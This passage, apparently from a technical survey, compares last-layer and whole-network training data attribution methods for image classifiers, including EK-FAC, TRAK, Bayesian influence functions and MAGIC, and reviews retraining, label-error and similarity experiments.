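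Stopping the iterations early distorts the scores. After J iterations with step size α, the result is close to the fully converged result with an extra damping of 1/(αJ). In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, the best step size for plain iterations on a CIFAR-10 network was 0.01, and the intended damping was 0.014. Stopping after 200 iterations would add a damping of 0.5, about 36 times the intended amount. Reducing the extra damping to 0.014 would take about 7,000 iterations. The distortion is greatest in the flattest directions, and that paper's experiments show that these directions contribute a great deal to good influence estimates.

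EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the iterations with a formula. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it for models with up to 52 billion parameters. It exploits the fact that for any linear layer, as for the head, the gradient on one example is an outer product, here of the layer's input and the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The calculation has four steps:

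1. Ignore the curvature that links different layers, so that each layer has a separate block.
2. Within a layer, treat the inputs and the output derivatives as statistically independent. The block then becomes a single Kronecker product of two small matrices, one averaged over the inputs and the other over the derivatives.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices, which together give the eigenvectors of the block.
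4. Measure the curvature along each of these eigenvectors directly, from gradients computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. This is the eigenvalue correction.

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of M³ + P³ operations. The analyst does this once and reuses the result for every test example.

An image classifier requires little memory. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image, the input matrix has a row for each combination of channel and filter position. The largest input matrix in ResNet-50 has 4,608 rows. Across all of ResNet-50's convolutions and its head, the small matrices have about 154 million entries, and the corrected eigenvalues add about 25 million. Together they take 0.7 gigabytes, less than half the memory of the exact Hessian for a ten-class head.

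Step 1 sets the cross block B to zero. The score for the whole network is then the head's score plus a separate term for each lower layer, which shows how much of it comes from the last layer. This score includes the encoder's own contribution but leaves out the part that depends on the encoder and head adjusting to each other. Convolutions also require assuming that derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same everywhere. Neither assumption is very plausible for photographs, where an object usually occupies neighbouring positions and tends to be near the centre.

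*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, which removes these approximations by combining the formula with the iterations. ASTRA starts with EK-FAC's answer, measures the remaining error against the Gauss–Newton matrix on a small batch, and multiplies that error by EK-FAC's approximate inverse before making the correction. The multiplication enlarges the corrections in flat directions, which would otherwise converge very slowly. In the paper's experiments, 200 to 300 iterations per test example were enough, and the improvement in LDS was especially large for a convolutional network.

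On CIFAR-10, 200 iterations with batches of 128 process 25,600 images, or about eight passes over the experiment's 3,072 training images. On ImageNet, 25,600 images would be only 2 per cent of one pass, although a larger network might need more iterations. Finding the most influential photographs in ImageNet would take far longer than solving for the curvature, because it also requires the gradient of every training photograph.

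### Smaller gradients, or no Hessian at all

*TRAK* approximates the network's output as a linear function of the parameters around their trained values. This gives a logistic regression whose input features are the network's gradients, which TRAK compresses. TRAK therefore uses the same kind of model as last-layer attribution, but with fixed gradients from every layer instead of fixed encoder features.

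ResNet-50 would have 25.6 million such gradient features per photograph. TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. A classical theorem shows that dot products between the short vectors are probably close to those between the originals. With 4,096 numbers per photograph, the whole ImageNet training set would take 21 gigabytes, not much more than the 16 gigabytes for the errors and head features. The curvature matrix shrinks to 4,096 rows. TRAK then applies a one-step Newton formula for removing an example from a logistic regression, averages over several networks trained on random subsets, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

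The method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than comparably accurate methods, which required training thousands of networks. It still takes more computation than a last-layer score because every training image needs a backward pass through each network in the ensemble. Using several checkpoints from one training run, or networks that have not finished training, reduces the computation with little loss of accuracy.

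*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the inverse Hessian with random sampling. The method takes noisy gradient steps from the trained parameters, with a penalty that pulls the parameters back towards their trained values. At each sampled setting, it records the loss on every training and test example. A training image is a proponent of a test image if their losses tend to rise and fall together, and the covariance of the two losses gives the size of the score. For a well-behaved loss, the leading term of this covariance is the damped influence function.

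The method works with any differentiable network and doesn't require fitting curvature, but each sample requires a forward pass over every training and test example under study. On a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters, it took around five times as long as EK-FAC. On the largest Pythia language models tested, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but that comparison covered only 400 training sequences and 18 test queries, so the computation for EK-FAC's large initial fit was spread over very few scores. EK-FAC's fitted matrices for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model took 41 gibibytes of disk space. EK-FAC would be better suited to searching all of ImageNet, because the 400 samples used for ResNet-9 would require 400 forward passes over all 1.28 million photographs.

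Software has also made whole-network attribution more accessible. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that can either store compressed gradients on disk for reuse or score training examples as it reads them and keep only the scores. The library divides EK-FAC's matrices among several processors. The table shows the largest model for which each of three libraries completed a full attribution on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

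| Library | Gradient dot products | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Bergson | 72 billion parameters | 14 billion |
| Kronfluence | 32 billion | 14 billion |
| dattri | 1.5 billion | 0.77 billion |

All three limits are far above the size of ResNet-50. Bergson is designed for language models and collects gradients only from linear layers, so it isn't the obvious choice for a convolutional network. Kronfluence's EK-FAC supports convolutions, and dattri includes vision tasks and still offers representer points.

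Bergson also includes MAGIC, which differentiates the final test loss through every step of training, and so accounts for changes to the encoder without needing a Hessian. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so MAGIC saves selected states and recomputes the others. For N training steps, its computation grows as N log N and its disk space as log N. Quirke and colleagues add a variant whose computation grows only in proportion to N, but whose disk space grows as the square root of N. They advise choosing the method closest to this full differentiation that the available time and hardware allow. MAGIC requires control of the training run, so it cannot be used on a finished model from elsewhere. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) also addresses the method's computing requirements, studying how best to estimate the influence of every training example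 on every test query when computation is limited.

### Where the restriction is still needed

If the encoder was frozen before the head's training began, the last layer is the right choice however much compute is available. The same reasoning applies to adapters, small sets of new weights that engineers add to a frozen model and train alone. Bergson computes gradients only for the adapter's weights, which reduces the number of gradient values by orders of magnitude while still covering every parameter that training changed.

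The restriction to the last layer also remains useful when an analyst can run only a forward pass or see only its results. A company might want to show the closest training examples beside each prediction as it is made, or an outside auditor might receive feature vectors and class probabilities but not the network. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) aims to make influence functions as fast as a forward pass at prediction time by doing the heavy computation beforehand. Last-layer scores are already that fast and need much less preparation.

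For very large language models, it may still be necessary to use only part of the network, but the last layer isn't an obvious choice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 2,560 features, that layer alone has 128 million weights, and the Kronecker matrix for its outputs takes 10 gigabytes. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used the multilayer perceptron blocks, which are pairs of linear layers that recur throughout the model, and found that influence was spread about evenly across the network's depth. Most of the Bayesian method's language experiments used only the attention weights, which control how a model combines information from different positions in a text.

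Computational limits are mostly no longer a reason to use only the last layer for an ordinary image classifier trained as a whole. The ResNet-56 for which Garima and colleagues resorted to the last layer in 2020 has about 850,000 parameters. Its exact Hessian would take 2.9 terabytes, but EK-FAC's small matrices would take only about 30 megabytes. An analyst who has the parameters and the training images can now compute a whole-network score for such a model on one graphics processor. Using only the last layer is then largely a habit, unless its scores better predict the results of retraining or the analyst needs them immediately.

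## Retraining experiments on image classifiers

The algebra shows that the encoder's part of an influence score can be large, but only retraining shows how much that part matters in a real classifier. The experiments support last-layer influence when an engineer trains only the head. They also show that retraining only the head is a bad substitute for retraining the whole network when the encoder learned from the same images. There is much less evidence on whether a gradient-based score works better with the whole network than with the last layer, because most comparisons also change several other things.

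### Training only the head

Koh and Liang trained an Inception head to tell dogs from fish while keeping the encoder fixed. The 1,800 training images therefore affected only the last layer during that training, so a last-layer influence function covers everything they changed. The classifier labeled 591 of 600 test images correctly.

Koh and Liang tested the scores with an attack on one test image at a time. They looked for a tiny change to a training image that would make the retrained head misclassify the test image. Differentiating the training image's influence score with respect to its pixels shows how to alter each pixel so that the test loss rises fastest. This requires derivatives through the whole encoder, since a pixel affects the head only through the feature vector. They changed the image in 100 small steps and retrained the head after each one, allowing only changes that would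 vanish if the image were saved with the usual 8 bits per colour.

Altering one training image flipped 335 of the 591 correct predictions, or 57 per cent. Altering two flipped 77 per cent, and altering ten flipped all but one. The alterations moved the images by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in feature space.

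The training images with the largest errors also had a real effect on the head. In a version of the attack against 30 test images of one dog, Koh and Liang altered a single training image that shows both a dog and a fish, and 16 of the 30 predictions flipped. The head had given that image's label a probability of 77 per cent, the lowest in the training set; the next lowest was 90 per cent. So when only the head is trained, a high score for a badly fitted image need not be an artefact of the formula.

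The attack is a demanding test of direction but not of size or ranking. It retrains after every step, so it can recover from errors in the estimate, and it does not check whether the scores rank all 1,800 images correctly. The training set was also small for a head with about 2,000 features, and Koh and Liang expect the attack to get harder with more training images. They ran their leave-one-out checks on MNIST instead, using the logistic regression and a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. For the convolutional network, the predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.86. The main support for last-layer influence on a frozen encoder is therefore the algebra and the general accuracy of influence functions for logistic regression, with the attack as supporting evidence.

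### Retraining the head instead of the network

If the last layer held most of what a network learns about individual images, an analyst could estimate each image's effect by retraining only that layer. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tried this on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, and compared the result with full retraining.

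For the full version, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 ResNet-50 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the images. About 2,800 networks trained on any given image, and about 1,200 did not. Comparing the two groups gives the image's memorization score and its influence on each test image, which is the difference in how often the two groups classify the test image correctly. Feldman and Zhang treated a memorization score of 0.25 as significant. They called a training image and a test image a high-influence pair if the two images had the same label, the influence was at least 0.15 and the training image's memorization score was at least 0.25.

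Two checks suggest that these estimates are good enough to serve as a standard. When Feldman and Zhang selected high-influence pairs twice, from separate sets of 2,000 networks, about 82 per cent of the pairs in each selection also appeared in the other. They then removed all the training images in high-influence pairs and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Almost all of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent.

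For the faster version, Feldman and Zhang started with one ResNet-50 trained on all 50,000 images and stored its feature vector for each image. They then trained 4,000 new linear heads from random weights, each on a random 70 per cent of the stored vectors, which cut the training time by a factor of 720. The idea was reasonable because a head with 2,048 features and 100 classes has more than 200,000 parameters, enough in principle to memorize many labels.

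| | Full networks | Heads on a fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Images that trained the encoder | the same random 70 per cent | all |
| Test accuracy | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Training images with a memorization score above 0.25 | 18,099 | 38 |
| High-influence pairs | 1,015 | 457 |

By full retraining, 36 per cent of the training images are memorized. By retraining the head, fewer than one in a thousand are.

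The accuracies explain the gap. The original network, trained on all the images, scored 75.9 per cent. Withholding 30 per cent of the images lowered the full networks' accuracy by 3.6 percentage points but hardly lowered the heads' accuracy, because the encoder had already learned from the images withheld from the heads. Suppose a photograph of a wolf is labelled "fox". When the encoder trained on it, gradient descent moved the photograph's feature vector in among those of real foxes, so a head that has never trained on the photograph will still label it "fox". With invented numbers, full networks might label it "fox" 98 per cent of the time when it is in the training set and 10 per cent when it is not, for a memorization score of 0.88. The heads might do so 99 and 97 per cent of the time, for a score of 0.02. A pattern of this kind would produce the counts in the table.

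The 457 pairs from the heads are harder to interpret. Feldman and Zhang saw no visual similarity in most of them, whereas the images in pairs from full networks usually look alike. Still, the training images did change what these heads predicted. With 2,800 heads in one group and 1,200 in the other, the standard error of an influence estimate is at most 0.017, and the threshold of 0.15 is almost nine times that. The paired images may look different because heads trained on the same features differ very little, so a test image close to the boundary between two classes can switch sides whenever the boundary shifts slightly, and any training image that shifts it gets a high score. If so, the pairs describe the heads correctly but are misleading about the network.

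Feldman and Zhang's result is strong evidence against retraining only the head as a shortcut. Last-layer influence functions estimate the effect of retraining the head on a fixed encoder, so the result also counts against them to the extent that their estimates are accurate. But we can't tell from it how well gradient-based scores work on a network trained as a whole. Last-layer TracIn uses checkpoints from early in training, when the wolf labelled "fox" still had a large error and its features had not yet moved. Heads trained on the final features carry no information about that period. Counting the images above a threshold also doesn't measure how well the scores rank them. If the heads gave memorized images scores of 0.02 and typical ones 0.001, the ranking could still be good, and Feldman and Zhang report no rank correlation for memorization.

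### Which layers hold the wrong labels

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, put a similar question to each layer in turn, using labels they had made wrong on purpose. They changed 10 per cent of the training labels at random and trained networks until they fitted almost all the labels, right and wrong. The retraining test then had three steps:

1. Reset one layer to its initial random weights and freeze all the others.
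2. Train that layer for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the data, on the correctly labelled images only.
3. Show the network the mislabelled images and count how often it gives the wrong label from the original training.

A ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 gave the wrong label almost every time for most choices of layer, including the last few. The retrained head reproduced the errors even though its training data contained no mislabelled images. This directly confirms what Feldman and Zhang inferred from their counts.

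It also shows, as their experiment could not, that most of the other layers are just as dispensable. So an analyst can't fix the problem by looking for the network's memory of an image in a single lower layer. That memory is spread over several layers, and the rest of the network usually holds enough of it to make up for the loss of one.

If the network still gives the wrong labels after a layer is retrained, the other layers must have contained enough to produce them. If it stops, the layer may have been essential, or the retraining may have found different weights that suit the clean images equally well. When Maini and colleagues retrained the fifth layer on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70 per cent partway through but ended below 10 per cent.

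Memorizing random label errors is an extreme kind of memorization, so Maini and colleagues repeated the test with correctly labelled but unusual images, removing these from the retraining data instead of the mislabelled ones. Whichever layer they retrained, the network still classified all the unusual images correctly.

In another experiment in the same paper, Maini and colleagues did no retraining. They replaced one layer's final weights with its weights from an earlier checkpoint and left the other layers unchanged. The networks had learned few of the wrong labels before the 30th epoch, but restoring the last layer's weights from before then hardly reduced accuracy on the mislabelled images. The layers that did affect this accuracy differed between architectures, and were the same layers that mattered for correctly labelled images.

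Their gradient measurements support the opposite conclusion and matter more for attribution. During training, the mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much gradient to each layer, including the last, as the other nine tenths. For most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels, the two contributions had a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer, so they largely cancelled and the weights moved much less than either group's gradient alone would have moved them.

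A mislabelled image can therefore produce a large last-layer gradient even though the network can memorize it without the last layer. This is a good reason not to extend Feldman and Zhang's negative result to gradient-based scores. A last-layer gradient could flag the wolf labelled "fox" even when retraining the head would reveal nothing unusual about it.

### Leave-one-out tests and their noise

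In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence function estimates with the results of leave-one-out retraining on increasingly large networks. They concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones.

The experiments began with Iris, a table of four measurements on each of 150 flowers, because a network for such a small problem has a Hessian that a computer can invert exactly. With one hidden layer of five units and weight decay, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97. Without weight decay it was 0.51, and the Hessian could be inverted only after damping was added. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making the network deeper also lowered it.

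For image networks, they removed the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image, one at a time, and continued training from the finished weights after each removal. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, in networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
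| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG-13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG-14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Each correlation in this seemingly regular decline comes from a single test image and 40 deletions. With 40 points, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.31 in either direction, so the three lowest MNIST values can't be distinguished from zero. The results also depended heavily on the test image. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.36 for one test image and 0.09 for a second. On the small convolutional network, which follows Koh and Liang's design, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images with high losses, and it fell sharply for training images outside the top of the ranking.

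On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and two test photographs, one of a kit fox and one of a Gila monster. They removed each of the 50 most influential training photographs in turn, each time training for two more epochs, about 5 per cent of the original training. The correlations were very low for both test photographs. They don't mention restricting the calculation to the last layer, so the result isn't specific evidence against last-layer scores.

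The poor correlation may not count against influence functions at all. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test photographs fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. Removing one of 1.28 million photographs is unlikely to change the loss by anywhere near 0.68. The changes used as ground truth were therefore mostly due to unfinished training, and even a perfect estimate of influence would have correlated poorly with them. Basu and colleagues make this point and suggest removing groups of images instead. *Under the Influence*, published in 2026, reports that researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out target because it is sensitive to randomness in retraining.

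In a reply, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues place more of the blame on how influence functions were tested. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found that neither depth nor width had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. They attribute the disagreement with the earlier work to its lack of statistical tests.

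The results may also differ because the experiments retrained different layers. Epifano and colleagues computed gradients for the last layer only, and after removing a flower they retrained only that layer. With the lower layers fixed in both the estimate and the retraining, as in transfer learning, the problem is a logistic regression however deep the encoder is, so depth should make little difference. Basu and colleagues describe retraining the models and don't mention freezing any layers. If they retrained every layer, the two experiments measured different things and both could be right.

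In the reply, too, last-layer estimates did badly for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Only a small fully connected network on MNIST gave a significant correlation. Epifano and colleagues don't make clear whether they again retrained only the top layer. If they did, the failure must come from the head itself, for instance from incomplete convergence or an unstable inverse Hessian. If they retrained the whole network, the failure could also come from leaving the encoder out of the estimates.

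They have two complaints about the method of testing. The first is that a rank correlation can hide large errors. They show two sets of estimates, both with a correlation of about 0.85, but one tracks the measured changes in loss closely and the other departs from them considerably. This matters more to an analyst who wants to predict how much a loss will change than to one who only wants a ranking. The second complaint, which seems more serious, is about continuing training from the finished weights. After a deletion, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped about on MNIST. The jumps suggest that the network had left the minimum where training had ended, and an influence function describes only the neighbourhood of that minimum.

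Epifano and colleagues also warn that the last layer of a modern network can be so large that its Hessian becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that some directions are far flatter than others and small errors grow when a computer inverts it. They cite the noisy ImageNet results as an example. Ill-conditioning is a real danger for a last layer with 1,000 classes, but it doesn't explain those results well, because the noise was in the losses after retraining, which can be measured without an inverse Hessian. The reply concludes that, because the tests are flawed, their poor results are not evidence that influence functions are inaccurate.

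### Comparisons on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score has the advantage that removing half the training data at a time produces effects large enough to measure reliably. *TRAK* reports this score for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using 100 random halves of each training set and five networks per half. The methods compared cover different parts of the network.

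| Method | Part of the network | How it scores a training image |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | last layer | gradients and an iterative estimate of the inverse Hessian |
| Feature similarity | input to the last layer | dot product of feature vectors, negative if the labels differ |
| TracIn | all layers | dot products of compressed gradients over several checkpoints |
| TRAK | all layers | compressed gradients and a curvature matrix, averaged over several networks |

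TRAK performed almost as well as the much slower datamodels, while the other three methods did much worse on both datasets. The TRAK paper reports that influence estimators significantly underperform and that similarity-based measures make no meaningful predictions about retrained networks.

TracIn used gradients from every layer and still did badly, so covering the encoder isn't enough on its own. TRAK also differs from the last-layer influence function in how it treats curvature, in training its networks on different random subsets and, for these two datasets, in setting small scores to zero. Any of these differences could account for part of its lead.

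The last layer also allows a better influence function than the one in this comparison. The experimenters restricted it to the last layer because the iterative calculation diverged or ran out of memory when they included more of the network. They ran 5,000 iterations and note that running more helped significantly, so the estimate may not have converged. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they could have avoided this error by inverting the head's Hessian directly. Because the calculation was slow, they scored only 50 to 100 test images with it, compared with 2,000 for the benchmark as a whole.

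Even an exact last-layer score can reach only a limited correlation in this test. Suppose that the output for a test image varies across the retrained networks for two unrelated reasons, changes to the head and changes to the encoder. A method that predicts the head's part perfectly and the encoder's part not at all then reaches a correlation equal to the square root of the head's share of the variance, which is 0.5 for a share of a quarter and 0.2 for a share of a twenty-fifth. The two parts may well be related in practice, which would raise the maximum correlation. An experimenter could measure the head's share by training new heads on the same random halves with the encoder fixed, and comparing their outputs with those of the fully retrained networks. Feldman and Zhang did something close to this, and their heads lost hardly any accuracy when 30 per cent of the images were removed, which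 suggests that the head's share is small on CIFAR-100.

Feature similarity does better in a deletion test in the TRAK paper. The test used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, the researchers removed the training pairs that a method ranked as most helpful, trained ten new models from scratch and measured how much the match between the target image and its caption weakened.

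| Ranking method | Fall after removing 50 pairs | Fall after removing 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of CLIP's final features | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| TracIn | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Similarity of the final features uses no gradients, yet it found more important training pairs than TracIn did with gradients from the whole model. TRAK found far more important ones than either. How a method uses gradients seems to matter at least as much here as which layers they come from.

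Hong and colleagues changed only the approximation to the Hessian. More accurate approximations generally gave better attribution. The exact Hessian and its Gauss–Newton approximation gave the highest LDS. Removing the blocks that link different layers lowered it, EK-FAC lowered it further, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the correction to the eigenvalues, gave the lowest. All five did worse as the networks got deeper.

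The importance of each approximation depended on how long the network had trained. In a network eight layers deep, after 10 epochs, replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for 72 per cent of the total fall in LDS, and removing the links between layers accounted for 13 per cent. After 1,000 epochs, the shares were 5 per cent and 47 per cent. The gaps between methods had narrowed by then, so the 47 per cent is a share of a smaller total fall. Still, the links between layers seem to matter most in networks that have trained for a long time, as the classifiers people want to explain usually have.

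This favours attribution that covers the whole network and keeps the interactions between layers, but it doesn't show how exact curvature for the head alone would compare with approximate curvature for every layer. Hong and colleagues also didn't test any convolutional networks.

None of these experiments uses the same retrained image classifiers to compare a gradient-based score computed for the last layer with the same score computed for the whole network. They also use networks no larger than roughly ResNet-50, so they don't show how last-layer scores perform on the much larger vision models now in use.

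## Tests on image classifiers that need no retraining

Most papers also check attribution scores in quicker ways than retraining. Researchers search for planted label errors, look at the images a method ranks highest, or check by program whether those images belong to the right class. These tests show that last-layer scores can find images of the right class and many label errors, but do poorly on tasks that depend on differences within a class. The tests don't measure how a prediction would change if a given training image were left out of training.

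### Finding wrong labels

In 2018, Yeh and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish automobiles from horses in CIFAR-10 after flipping 40 per cent of the labels. Its test accuracy was 55 per cent, little better than guessing. They then simulated an inspector who checked the training images in ranked order and corrected the wrong labels, and they retrained the model on the corrected data. Over five random splits of the data, ranking by representer coefficients uncovered as many errors as ranking by influence functions and led to a more accurate retrained model. Both rankings did better than a random order.

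The retraining here measures how useful a ranking is for cleaning a dataset. It doesn't test individual scores, because the inspector corrects labels in bulk and the accuracy is an average over the whole test set. Accuracy was higher after labels were corrected in the representer order, possibly because the errors near the top of that list had lowered accuracy more, but the experiment doesn't show that the coefficients measure this effect.

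The representer ranking also involves very little attribution. Yeh and colleagues sorted the images by the size of each image's coefficient for its own label. For a softmax head, that size is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the probability of the label, so the order is the same as sorting by training loss. The experiment also provides little evidence about encoders, because a logistic regression has no encoder to train.

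Garima and colleagues ran a similar test on a deep network, a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. The errors lowered its test accuracy from 93.4 to 87.0 per cent. They applied TracIn, influence functions and representer points to the last layer only. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50 per cent for each of the other two methods. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also improved test accuracy the most.

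TracIn probably did better because it also used earlier checkpoints, when the mislabelled images had larger errors. Influence functions and representer points used only the final network. By then, the network fitted 99.6 per cent of the training labels, which must include at least 96 per cent of the wrong ones, so most mislabelled images no longer had a large error.

The MNIST network was small enough for Garima and colleagues to apply TracIn and influence functions to all its parameters, and TracIn again found more errors. But the two experiments also used different datasets and networks, so comparing them can't show whether including the lower layers helps.

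The last layer should be enough to find many label errors. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) explains that gradient methods for this task rely on mislabelled examples having unusually large gradients that point against those of normal examples. In the last layer, a dog labelled "fish" and a correctly labelled dog with similar features have a strongly negative gradient product. An engineer can therefore score every training image against a small set of trusted images and inspect the most negative scores first. Maini and colleagues measured the same opposition between mislabelled and correctly labelled images in every layer, including the last.

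Newer results are good on simple images and less clear on harder ones. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST training set by self-influence, without adding any label errors, and inspected the top 20 images. They judged 16 to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including some threes that look more like eights. Their influence scores had an LDS of only 0.50 on MNIST, so evidently a method can find suspicious labels well without predicting the effects of retraining very accurately.

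*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports detecting over 90 per cent of flipped MNIST labels with less than 1 per cent false positives. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, mislabelled images still scored higher on average but were harder to separate from the rest. The paper lists the last-layer Hessian, limited training data and the model's complexity among the likely causes, and leaves extending the Hessian to more layers for future work. It is therefore unknown how much of the weaker result is due to restricting the Hessian to the last layer.

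### Looking at the retrieved images

Garima and colleagues also applied TracIn to the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using checkpoints from epochs 30, 60 and 90. They compressed each gradient to 1,472 numbers, left out training images that the network misclassified, and displayed three proponents and three opponents for each of five test photographs. Most of the proponents had the test image's label. Many opponents showed things the network could plausibly confuse with the test image's subject, such as castles for a church and French bulldogs for a Boston bull terrier. The network had misclassified one test photograph, of a microphone, as a band-aid. That photograph's top proponents showed a different style of microphone, and the researchers suggest adding training images that resemble the photograph more closely.

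They rightly state that these examples are not meant as an evaluation. On ResNet-50, the sign of a last-layer TracIn score depends largely on the labels, so most proponents would share the test image's label even if the scores were unrelated to the effect of removing a training image.

In 2018, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the Animals with Attributes photographs to over 90 per cent accuracy, then inspected the training images that representer points and last-layer influence functions retrieved for it. For a photograph of three grizzly bears, both methods returned similar-looking grizzly bears as proponents and look-alikes from other classes as opponents. For a rhinoceros, representer points returned elephants and zebras as opponents, while influence functions returned images that were not useful.

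This network misclassified 15 of the 181 antelopes in the test set, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images counted against "antelope" in all 12 cases. They show antelopes but have labels such as "zebra" or "elephant", which name another animal in the picture. Yeh and colleagues conclude that these labels taught the network to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside larger animals. They propose removing such images or allowing several labels per image. The network also classified one of the four images as a deer. It misclassified 8 of the 863 antelopes in the training set, 6 of them as deer.

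That account may be correct, but the representer values don't establish it. The mistake depends on the difference between the deer logit and the antelope logit, and an image that lowers both by the same amount favours neither animal. Yeh and colleagues don't report the four images' shares of the deer logit or the comparison with correctly classified antelopes. The most direct check would be to correct the four labels, retrain the network and count how many of the 12 antelopes it still classifies as deer.

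Training images that look right are weak evidence for a tracing method, because much simpler rules find them too. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) measured how often the top-ranked training image had the class that the network predicted for the test image. For MobileNetV2, a compact image network, trained on CIFAR-10, choosing the training image with the most similar final features gave a matching class practically every time, without using gradients. On MNIST, choosing the image with the most similar pixels, which doesn't use the network's parameters at all, gave a matching class 94 per cent of the time. Zhu and Cangelosi show a convincing example, a samosa whose proponents are other samosas and whose opponents include gyoza and apple pie, but a nearest-neighbour search might well have found the same samosas.

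### Differences within a class

Hanawa and colleagues also devised a harder test. They sorted a dataset's classes at random into two groups and trained a network to tell only the groups apart. Cats and trucks might both belong to group A, for example. For each correctly classified test image, they checked whether the top-ranked training image came from the same original class. A cat image would pass if the top-ranked image was also of a cat, but not if it was of a truck. They repeated this ten times with 500 test images each time. The table gives the pass rates for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, all using cosine similarity.

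| What the score compares | Same class, ten-class network | Same original class, two-group network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Final features | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Features from all hidden layers | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Loss gradients over all parameters | 0.99 | 0.54 |

If each group holds five of the original classes, a random image from the right group passes the test one time in five. Final features did only slightly better than that, and hardly better than raw pixels. The network only had to separate two groups, so its last layer had lost much of the information that distinguishes a cat from a truck in the same group, while earlier layers had kept more of it. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, where this test is much easier, final features scored 0.89, pixels 0.95 and whole-network gradients 0.97.

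Hanawa and colleagues didn't test gradients from the last layer alone, but algebra gives a rough estimate of how well these gradients would work. With two classes, an image's two errors are equal and opposite, so the error part of the cosine between two last-layer gradients is 1 if the labels agree and −1 if they don't. This cosine therefore ranks images with the right label in the same order as the final features do, apart from the effect of any constant term. Its pass rate should be close to 0.32, compared with 0.54 when the gradients cover the whole network.

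This is a clear disadvantage for the last layer, but the test measures whether an explanation will seem reasonable to a user, and a training image can affect a prediction without resembling the test image. When influence functions were tested on a logistic regression trained on MNIST, the training image with the highest influence belonged to the predicted class only 26 per cent of the time. Yet Koh and Liang found that influence functions on a model of this kind predict the results of retraining very closely. Hanawa and colleagues trace such failures to a few images with very large gradients, which rank highest for many test images regardless of class. Some of those images may have the largest effects, in which case a method that ranks them highest is correct but scores worse on the test.

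The final features did better on a third check in the same study, which compared rankings from a trained network with rankings from a network with random weights. A score that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. On MNIST, the correlation between the two networks' rankings was 0.78 for features from all hidden layers and 0.24 for the final features. Some of the lower layers' success seems to come from information already present in the pixels. This is less of a concern for MobileNetV2, where both correlations were below 0.1.

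### Replacing the network with a simpler model

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared final features with whole-network gradients in another way. They fitted a simple model to stand in for the network. Its logit for each class is a constant plus

Σ wᵢ K(xᵢ, x′),

where K measures the similarity between training image xᵢ and test image x′, and training sets the weights wᵢ. As in a representer decomposition, each term is one training image's share of the logit.

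One version of K is the cosine similarity of the two images' final features. Another uses the gradient of each logit with respect to all the network's parameters. It takes the dot product of the two images' gradients for each class, sums these products over the classes and divides by the gradients' lengths. The gradient of a logit with respect to its own row of the head is the feature vector f, so the head contributes f · f′ to the sum once for each class. The final-feature version keeps only this part of the sum.

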